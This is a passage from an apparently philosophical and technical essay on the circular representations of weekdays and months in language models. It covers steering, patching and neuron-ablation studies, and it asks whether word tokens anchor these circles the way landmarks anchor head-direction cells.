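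The experiments of Engels and colleagues are good evidence that the two models read the day from its position on the circle, but they don't show that the models find the answer by moving round it. Shifting the activation from Monday's point to Tuesday's moves the answer on by one day if a model answers by rotation. The same happens if the model looks up the answer in a table, because the shift makes it look up Tuesday instead of Monday.

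### Steering the answer

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied how a model represents the answer rather than the day in the question. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, which gave seven points, and fitted a smooth closed curve through them.

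The model's answers form a loop too. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to "Friday" and much of the rest to "Thursday" and "Saturday", so its probabilities are similar when the answers are neighbouring days. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of days along the curve of activations and along the matching curve of probabilities. The two distances had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When they measured straight lines between the activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53.

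They then steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the circle, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce the natural sequence of probabilities, and found ones that followed the curve.

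The shape of the circle therefore affects the model's output, which we would not expect if the model had only memorised a table of labels. But the model has already computed the answer by layer 28, so the experiment shows how an activation near the end of the network turns into probabilities. It does not show how the model got from "four days after Monday" to Friday.

### Six plus August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced that calculation in the same model. They found that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

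The pattern of mistakes counts against rotation. "Four months after January" and "four months after November" need the same turn, so a model that rotated would be equally accurate on both. Llama answered every month question correctly when the starting month's number plus the interval was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was more than 12. For weekdays, the figures were 95% and 65%. Larger intervals, which are harder in general and ran up to two full cycles in some questions, may explain part of the gap. But even with intervals of twelve or less, Llama correctly answered only about two-thirds of the month questions that went past December.

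To find where the addition happens, the researchers searched for a few directions in the activation that they could patch separately. At the last token, just before a block of neurons in layer 18, they could change either the month or the interval on its own. Just after that block, they could no longer do this cleanly, but they could change the answer. The results were similar for months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums.

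They then patched between different kinds of question.

1. They copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months. The model usually answered "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions without any patching. For all three kinds of calendar or clock question, patching at layer 18 gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.
2. They copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. In over 60% of such cases the model gave the expected number, here 14, or that number plus 100. It never gave a month.
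3. They compared questions with the same answer but different sums. March can come from a sum of 3 or of 15, and after patching, the model gave different numbers for the two.

The third result is the hardest to reconcile with rotation around the month circle, because 3 and 15 are the same point on that circle. The model's errors also seem to arise after the addition rather than during it, since patching still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time when the model had answered a month question wrongly.

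### The circles that do the adding

The model does the addition with circles that represent numbers. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by T share a point. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The table shows where three numbers sit on some of these circles and on a circle of twelve months.

| Period | Position of 2 | Position of 4 | Position of 14 |
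|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 72° | 252° |
| 12 (months) | 60° | 120° | 60° |

On the month circle, 14 is at the same point as 2, because both are February. On the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, 14 is at the same point as 4, which has the same last digit. The circle with period 20 puts 14 and 4 at different points.

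Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of its block, perform most of this computation. They form one group for each period. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow on that group's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points roughly at the sum. The researchers tested these neurons by silencing them, and then silencing every other neuron in the block instead. The first three rows cover intervals of up to one full cycle.

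| Question | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons silenced | All others in the block silenced | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Silencing just those two shifted probability from the correct month to the months on either side of it.

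Steering gave weaker support. The researchers located the number circles using only ordinary sums, then used them to change the sum in calendar questions. For example, steering the sum in "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but they had to multiply the change by ten, and it largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January".

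Feucht and colleagues still found a circle for the month in the question at the month token throughout the layers, as Engels and colleagues would expect. But at the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum at layer 18. They searched only the five directions in which the activations varied most, so they could have missed a circle in other directions. The patching results don't have this limitation because they show directly that the result at layer 18 works as a number.

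### Which day counts as one

Numbering the months makes January month 1, a starting point that an evenly spaced circle lacks. The model has trouble with sums past 12, which shows that this starting point affects its answers.

A correct answer doesn't depend on the choice of start. Suppose a model numbered the months from March, so that August was 6 and February was 12. "Six months after August" would give 6 + 6 = 12, which is February again. Whatever the numbering adds to the starting month, converting the sum back into a month takes away again:

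(month + shift + interval) − shift = month + interval

The shift cancels, as the fly's offset does, as long as the model uses the same numbering for input and output. It shows up only when the number is used outside calendar calculations, as when the researchers patched it into an ordinary sum.

This may be why the model can work with a strange numbering for weekdays. Feucht and colleagues at first assumed that Monday was 1, but when they patched weekday questions into ordinary sums, the numbers they got were consistently 4 too high, which would make Monday 5, Tuesday 6, and so on up to Sunday as 11. When they steered with the number circles, however, the results were most consistent if Saturday was 0, Sunday 1 and Monday 2. They suspect this is because the days have no standard numbering, but they do not claim to understand how the model numbers them.

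The two numberings may conflict less than they seem to. If Monday is 5, then the sums from 10 to 16 give the days from Saturday to Friday. For weekdays, the researchers steered only on the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, where 10 has the same position as 0, and 16 the same position as 6. Steering towards 0 would then be the same as steering towards 10, which is Saturday. This can't be the full explanation, because Tuesday (6) and Friday (16) would also share a position on these circles, so something else must distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues found that the numbers the model uses to output the word "Tuesday" are most similar to those for "16", which suggests that the two days are not always kept separate.

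A structuralist could say that the numbering adds structure that breaks the circle's symmetry, as the ninth cell did for the eight-cell ring. The numbers 1 to 12 have a first member, so pairing August with 8 determines every other pairing. But these pairings are only between points and numbers, not between points and months. The month when it is hot in Rome is the eighth because of how people number months, and the arithmetic would be the same if they numbered them differently.

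### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues asked whether the positions between two days on the weekday circle represent anything in the model. If the circle were a continuous scale, like the positions of a bump on a ring attractor, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent something between those two days. They ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the sensitivity measurements described below on Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL.

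They first fitted a closed curve through the seven days, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. But they steered at layer 2, on the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved the activation round the curve in equal steps, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. They found the same contrast with Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions, where they steered the weekday at layer 2 and the answer at layer 28. The smooth change that Wurgaft and colleagues saw therefore seems to depend on steering close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences between days.

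They also measured how sensitive the activation at layer 28 is to a tiny change at layer 2. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity stretched inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. Along the curve, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at them, Mistral 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. Over all directions together, the differences were only 12%, 30% and 1%, so the evidence for spokes in GPT-2 XL is weak.

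Engels and colleagues noticed that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" is shifted slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, and suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama with clock times, but they were at most 6.3°, while the gaps between days were at least 44°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

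They then tested whether the shifts affect the predicted hour, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the difference between early and late times and removed the part that lies along the curve. An equally large push in the remaining direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. This suggests that the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

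A point between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly each favoured one day. As the sentences became less certain, the activation moved inwards along the spoke joining one of the days to the centre, not around the circle towards the other day. When both days were equally likely, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre. The spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to distinguish clearly, so the evidence comes mainly from days two or three apart.

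Finally, the researchers took 49,678 passages from the web, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. The activations for each day were widely scattered, and many seemed to lie between days. To find out why, the researchers replaced the last word of each passage with each of the other six days, which gave seven activations with the same preceding text. Changing the preceding text moved all seven points together and sometimes changed the size of the circle, but hardly turned it. Subtracting the shared movement reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and the points formed seven separate clusters.

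Gupta and colleagues state several limits. They studied only weekdays, whose seven separate values make them especially likely to look discrete, and left continuous qualities such as colour for later work. The positions between days depend on the curve they fitted, and another curve might give different results. Researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or whether these regions reliably mark the activations that a model produces naturally. Part of the pattern comes from the day names among the model's possible outputs, although the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those names.

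The spokes weaken the idea that the model works out an answer by moving an activation smoothly round the circle. They fit better with a model that reads off the nearest day and then uses that day in some other computation. The circle can still represent the week even if it is discrete. The ring of eight cells had nothing between its cells either, and turning signals could still move its bump from one to the next.

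### What the models exploit

When Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions, it exploits the correspondence between its number circles and the last digits of numbers. The neurons in layer 18 respond to positions on those circles, the sum matters for the answer, and silencing the neurons ruins most of the answers. This comes close to meeting Shea's conditions. The month circle doesn't meet them at that step, because the sum would be the same if the twelve points were in a different order, as long as the model could still turn August's point into 8.

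In the early layers, where the model processes the question, the position on the circle works as a label. The direct evidence comes from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, not Llama 3.1 8B. This could satisfy a causal theorist, since a word regularly produces each position and each position regularly affects the answer. A structuralist also needs the angles between the points to matter.

The best evidence that the model uses the circle comes from the last layers, where points that are close together give similar probabilities. This doesn't help with a question that has one right answer, because Thursday is as wrong as Sunday when the answer is Friday. It could help with ordinary text, where the next word might be either of two neighbouring days, but none of these experiments tested whether the model would predict text less well if the days were out of order on the circle. Feucht and colleagues didn't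 study how the model converts 14 into February, so the model might use the month circle there.

The tests covered only questions that add an interval to a date. A circle would be most useful for finding the distance between two points, as in "How many months is it from July to September?", and a model might answer such questions differently.

Mistral 7B could still work by rotation, because Feucht and colleagues examined only Llama. Patching would test this fairly directly. If copying Mistral's activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum makes it output 14, Mistral adds as Llama does. If it outputs 2, or no number at all, rotation remains possible.

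## Whether tokens anchor these circles as landmarks anchor the bump

The shape of the weekday circle doesn't determine which point represents which day, just as the shape of the head-direction ring doesn't determine which cell represents north. But in a language model, the words themselves are an obvious candidate for the anchor.

### How a token picks out a point

Gupta and colleagues report that each of the seven weekday names is a single token in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. "Monday" therefore has the same embedding in every prompt, which leads to an activation near one particular point on the circle. The output layer compares the final activation with each token's stored list of numbers and gives the best match the highest probability, so a final activation near Friday's point makes "Friday" likely.

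These links anchor the circle as the ninth cell anchored the eight-cell ring. Even if the seven points were evenly spaced, the input "Monday" would produce only one of them.

Training determines which point on the circle represents which word, and two training runs could leave the circle rotated to different angles. Each model's later layers would learn to decode that model's own circle, so both models could give the same answers. The offset would cancel, as it does in the fly's steering circuit.

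The pairing can also go wrong. Suppose someone changed only the input side of a working model, so that "Monday" landed on Tuesday's point, "Tuesday" on Wednesday's, and so on. The model would complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Thursday". The fly made the same kind of mistake when its offset shifted after it had stored its goal.

So far the parallel with landmarks holds. The token is outside the circle and selects one position on it, and training could have paired the token with a different position.

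### Where the parallel breaks down

A landmark corrects a bump that keeps moving as the animal turns. The weekday circle has no such bump for a token to correct, and a weekday token only labels a position on the circle. When a model processes "The museum opens on Tuesday and closes on Sunday", it produces one activation near Tuesday's point and another near Sunday's, and neither represents the current day.

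The two kinds of link also change in different ways. Kim and colleagues used a laser and a moving scene to give flies a new offset within a few minutes. A token's embedding is part of the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. A long prompt in which "Monday" means Tuesday may change what later layers do with the word, but it doesn't change the embedding.

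Finally, each mention of a day has its own activation, because current models, unlike older word-embedding programs, adjust to a word's context (Millière, *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). "Monday" in a news report and "Monday" in a recipe start from the same embedding and end up at different points. But in the web passages that Gupta and colleagues studied, the context moved all seven points together and hardly turned the circle, so this difference matters less than it might.

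### A date in the prompt

A sentence such as "Today is Wednesday" comes closer to being a landmark. It concerns the present, it can differ from one conversation to the next, and it works without any change to the weights. It also supplies a missing term in a sum like the one for the bump:

weekday = today's weekday + days from now (mod 7)

"Tomorrow" is Thursday if today is Wednesday and Saturday if today is Friday. The sentence that gives today's weekday lines up days counted from now with the circle of names. It doesn't turn the circle itself, since Wednesday is next to Thursday either way.

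Chat systems often receive such a sentence without the user seeing it, because the companies that run them commonly put the current date before the user's prompt (*Dating the Model*, 2026). Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS add the date through their chat templates, the text that software wraps around each conversation. Qwen3's template has no date, but when the researchers used Qwen3 through the provider OpenRouter, with no instructions and no internet access, it still reported the current date. In an experiment with otherwise fixed instructions, the date may be the only part of the prompt that changes.

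Researchers can easily overlook this. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) screened 69 conference papers that named one of three groups of models, and found 16 that had run a model whose template inserts the current date by default. Running the same test a month later would give these models a slightly different prompt, as if someone had moved the card between a rat's two sessions.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether a date in the prompt resets everything that depends on the present. It reports two ways of measuring the year a model treats as current.

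1. They asked for it directly, for example by requesting a story that begins with the current year.
2. They gave the model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the past forms were less likely counted as the model's current year.

The second method is a good way to estimate when a model's training text ends. Across 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, its average error was 0.85 years.

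The researchers then put a different year in the prompt. Across 351 target years, the model's stated year changed to the target 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses changed to the target only 1.7% of the time. A model with 1990 in its prompt may therefore give the year as 1990 and still use the past tense for 1995, as in "In 1995 there was".

Moving a cue card shifts the whole head-direction ring, but a date in the prompt changes one of the model's estimates of the present and leaves another almost unchanged, much as the imaginary rat relearned the way to its food but not to its water. The model may therefore have no single "now" for a date to anchor.

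The study was about years, and weekdays might behave differently. To test this, one could put "Today is Wednesday" in a prompt and record the activation for "tomorrow" later in the prompt. If that activation lay near Thursday's point, and near Friday's when the prompt said "Thursday" instead, the model would be placing the present on its weekday circle. A date without a weekday adds a step. In an example from *Dating the Model*, a model gives the date as July 10, 2026, and would still have to work out that this was a Friday.

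"Today is Wednesday" links the present to a name, but it can select a point on the circle only if the token "Wednesday" is already linked to one. A rat that sees the card sees part of the room, whereas the model receives only a name for the day. How that name refers to a day in the world is a separate question.

### Shifting every weekday name by one

Suppose we train one model on the original text and another on a copy in which we replace every weekday name with the name of the next day. "Monday" becomes "Tuesday", "Sunday" becomes "Monday", and abbreviations change in the same way.

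van Adrichem and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they gave models further training on text with shifted years. The year implied by the verbs reached the target in only one of eight models. But those models had already learned from a huge amount of unshifted text, whereas in the thought experiment the shift is there from the start.

**If the text is fully symmetrical**, every sentence is exactly as common as its shifted version. "She left on Monday" occurs as often as "She left on Tuesday", and no other word appears more often with one day than with another. The shifted text then has the same statistics as the original, just as the table of seasons stayed the same when every season moved on by one place. A model trained on the shifted text would therefore be the same, apart from chance differences between training runs.

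If "weekend" and "church" stay the same, the shift changes which weekday names they occur near. In English text, "church" presumably occurs most often near "Sunday", and "weekend" near "Saturday" and "Sunday". After the shift, "church" occurs most often near "Monday", and "weekend" near "Sunday" and "Monday".

The simplest way for a model to fit this text is to keep everything inside the first model and exchange only the token links. "Monday" would get the input and output numbers that "Sunday" had, "Tuesday" would get those of "Monday", and so on. If each name is a single token, this model predicts the shifted text exactly as well as the first model predicts the original. Training would lead to this model if we exchanged the names' random starting numbers in the same way. The names have moved round the circle, which is still in the same position relative to "church".

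**If those words are shifted too**, the link between "church" and "Sunday" is restored. Imagined as real text, it would come from a community whose whole week runs a day later than ours, so they call our Monday "Sunday" and go to church on it. Their sentences about the week read just like ours, so a model trained on them would have the same circle, with "Sunday" at the same point, even though the word refers to a different day.

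The table shows how a model trained on each text should complete three sentences.

| Beginning of the sentence | Fully symmetrical text | Real text | Only the names shifted | Names and related words shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two days from Monday is" | Wednesday | Wednesday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| "Many people go to church on" | no favourite | Sunday | Monday | Sunday |
| "The weekend starts on" | no favourite | Saturday | Sunday | Saturday |

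Samoa and American Samoa are a real example close to the last column. They lie on opposite sides of the International Date Line, so their clocks show the same time but their calendars are a day apart. "We go to church on Sunday" can be true in both places, though it refers to different days.

A structuralist can object that real text contains much more than customs. If both Samoas report the same eclipse, one will date it a day later than the other, so their texts will differ. This is the wider-structure reply again, with the same limit. The reports link "Sunday" to a date, and the date to the word "eclipse", but they help to identify a day only if something already links "eclipse" to an event in the sky. If we also shifted the eclipses and everything else by a day, the texts would match again.

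Tokens therefore fix which word each point on the circle goes with, but they may not fix which actual day it goes with, since the same tokens and circle could serve two communities whose Sundays fall on different days.

### Rearranging the week within a prompt

Experimenters have given the weekdays a new order within a single prompt, which is less drastic than rewriting the training text. This is the closest equivalent so far to a cue rotation in a language model.

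In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) first arranged unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on an invented ring. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of neighbouring pairs in random order. After enough pairs, the model's activations for the words formed the same ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the invented ring.

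Park and colleagues also tested whether the model's predictions depended on this arrangement. They moved the activation for the last word in the prompt to another word's position along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% when they changed nothing. Using three directions raised the figure to 77%. They regard the test as preliminary and conclude that the arrangement affects predictions to some extent but doesn't fully explain them.

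They then shuffled the days of the week into a new ring, linking days that are not neighbours in the calendar. The calendar circle remained in the two main directions of variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough pairs in the prompt, the model still followed the new ring when it predicted the next day.

Moving a landmark has a different effect. In the mice that Ajabi and colleagues recorded, traces of several pairings could coexist, but the bump could be in only one place at a time, whereas the language model could hold both arrangements at once.

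Some new orders would make this a weak test. If weekdays follow the same pattern of waves as the months, the model already has a second circle on which the days run Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. A prompt that taught this order might seem to create a ring that already existed. Comparing the activations with those from a prompt without the pairs would show whether it did.

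Stating the new order outright can have a stronger effect than listing pairs. David and Fomin (*Context Is King*, 2026) gave models a rule beginning "the only valid order is: Wednesday, Monday" and measured activations just before the answer. They scored how well the distances between the days matched each order, with 1 as a perfect match. In Gemma-31B, the average score was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the calendar order.

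In the two largest models tested, the answers depended on this arrangement. Replacing one day's activation with a second day's made the model name the day that followed the second day in the new order. Smaller models did worse. Qwen-9B kept the calendar order, and Llama-3.1-8B, which Park and colleagues used, did not form the new order.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both found the calendar order at the weekday names. Park and colleagues averaged activations at those names and found the calendar circle still dominant. David and Fomin found the new order only towards the end of the sentence, so the prompt changes what the model represents after it has read the name.

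Models also form new arrangements more easily than they use them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the main result of Park and colleagues but finds that models have difficulty using the new arrangements. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that worked examples in the prompt help.

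Both weekday experiments changed which days are neighbours, so neither was a true cue rotation. Moving a card turns all the preferred directions together and keeps their order. A list of neighbouring pairs, such as Monday and Tuesday, couldn't turn the week in this way, because shifting every name by one gives the same seven pairs. The score that David and Fomin used depends only on distances, so a rotation wouldn't change it either.

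A true cue rotation would need something that stays put while the names move. For example, a prompt could describe a town where people go to church on Monday and the weekend is Sunday and Monday, and then ask when the offices reopen. The right answer is Tuesday. There are at least two ways for a model to get there:

- It could settle on the point where our working week starts, which is Monday's, and convert that point into "Tuesday" for this town. The prompt would then have changed the pairing of points with words, as a moved card changes the offset.
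- It could go straight to Tuesday's point. The names would then keep their usual points, and only the customs would have moved.

Patching might distinguish the two methods. Researchers could copy the activation from just before the answer, at a layer where the model has computed a point but not yet a word, into an ordinary prompt. The model should then output "Monday" if it uses the first method and "Tuesday" if it uses the second.

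### Whether a text-only model can represent days

A model's points may be tied only to the names of days, not to the days themselves. Williams takes up this problem for models trained only on text, with only text as input and output. He starts from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable, and an octopus listens in. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It may send a sensible answer to a message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think it has no idea what a coconut is.

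A structuralist might answer that the octopus, or the model, has internal states whose relations match those of things in the world. Williams agrees that such matches exist but points out that they might be by-products. The text has its own structure, which also resembles the world's. If a model succeeds because its circle matches the way people write about weekdays, the circle's match with the actual week doesn't help explain that success.

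Williams therefore looks to the model's training to determine what counts as success for it. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spread slowly and most people still wrote "Warsaw". For a model trained only to predict the next token, "Warsaw" would still be a good answer. Many models are also trained in a second stage on people's ratings of their answers. Williams argues that this stage rewards answers for being true or helpful, so "Warsaw" would be a mistake for a model trained this way.

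The same could happen with weekdays. If a government moved the weekend to Friday and Saturday and writers were slow to adjust, "The weekend starts on Saturday" would be a success for the first model and an error for the second. The two models could have identical circles and still differ in what makes them correct, just as the two rats had identical rings but different training.

A model trained only on prediction could still represent the world to help it predict text. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting a model's activations to match the world more closely, separately adjusting them to match the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. The test works only where the world and the statistics of text differ. They may differ for Australia, which people probably mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

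He discusses an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) that provides partial evidence. They pushed a model's activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the cities' countries. But they didn't test the rival explanation based on the statistics of text.

This test could be run on the weekday circle, where the gaps between days are uneven although real days are equally long. If evening out the gaps improved a model's answers, that would suggest that matching the spacing of the real week matters. But the test can't show which day each point stands for, because rotating the circle leaves the gaps unchanged.

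There are two main replies to the octopus argument, and both look beyond the circle for an anchor.

We can refer to Max Newman without having met him because people who knew him passed his name on. Perhaps the model's "Sunday" refers to Sundays in the same way, since the model learned the word from people who use it for that day. This would settle the Samoan case, because two identical models could refer to different days if different people wrote their training text.

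Williams mentions a version of this reply in which a model's states correlate with words and the words correlate with things. He doubts that words correlate with things strongly enough, since people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. News reports are a partial exception for weekdays, because reporters often name the day when something has just happened. A name's history may also matter more than how often people use it when the thing it names is present.

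A bigger problem is that borrowed reference applies most directly to the words a model produces. The point on the circle might represent only the word "Sunday", while speakers connect the word to the day. A causal theorist can treat the links from day to word and from word to point as one chain, but then has to say which stage the point represents. The same question arises for the rat's cell 1, which could stand for the card or for the card's effect on the eye.

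Williams sets aside systems that act on the world, such as a robot that uses a language model to find a sponge and clean up a spilled drink. Text alone can't complete their tasks, but not every practical task ties a point on the weekday circle to an actual day. If someone asks a model to book a table for Monday, it only has to copy "Monday" into the restaurant's form, because the customer and the restaurant will know which day that means.

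Suppose instead that a model controls the doors of a church. A clock gives it the number of days since its installation, and it has to unlock the doors every Sunday. To do this, it has to match a count of real days to points on its circle. If the match is off by one day, the doors open on Monday instead of Sunday, even though the model does every calendar sum correctly. A use-based theorist can say the model has the wrong day for the same reason that the rat at the wrong wall has the wrong direction.

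Here the clock and the task, not the token, anchor the point to the day, and they could do so even if the model's points had no names.

| | Landmark and head-direction ring | Weekday token and circle | "Today is Wednesday" in a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is anchored | The bump, to a direction in the animal's surroundings | A point on the circle, to a word | "Today" and "tomorrow", to weekday names |
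| By what | Learned connections from visual cells | Weights in the input embedding and output layer | A sentence the model has just read |
| How it can change | Within minutes, through new experience | Through further training or direct editing of the weights | With every new prompt |
| What would count as error | A bump that doesn't match the animal's heading, on accounts that fix a correct offset | The wrong word; the wrong day only if speakers or a task settle which day is right | Saying that tomorrow is Friday; the sentence itself may also be false |
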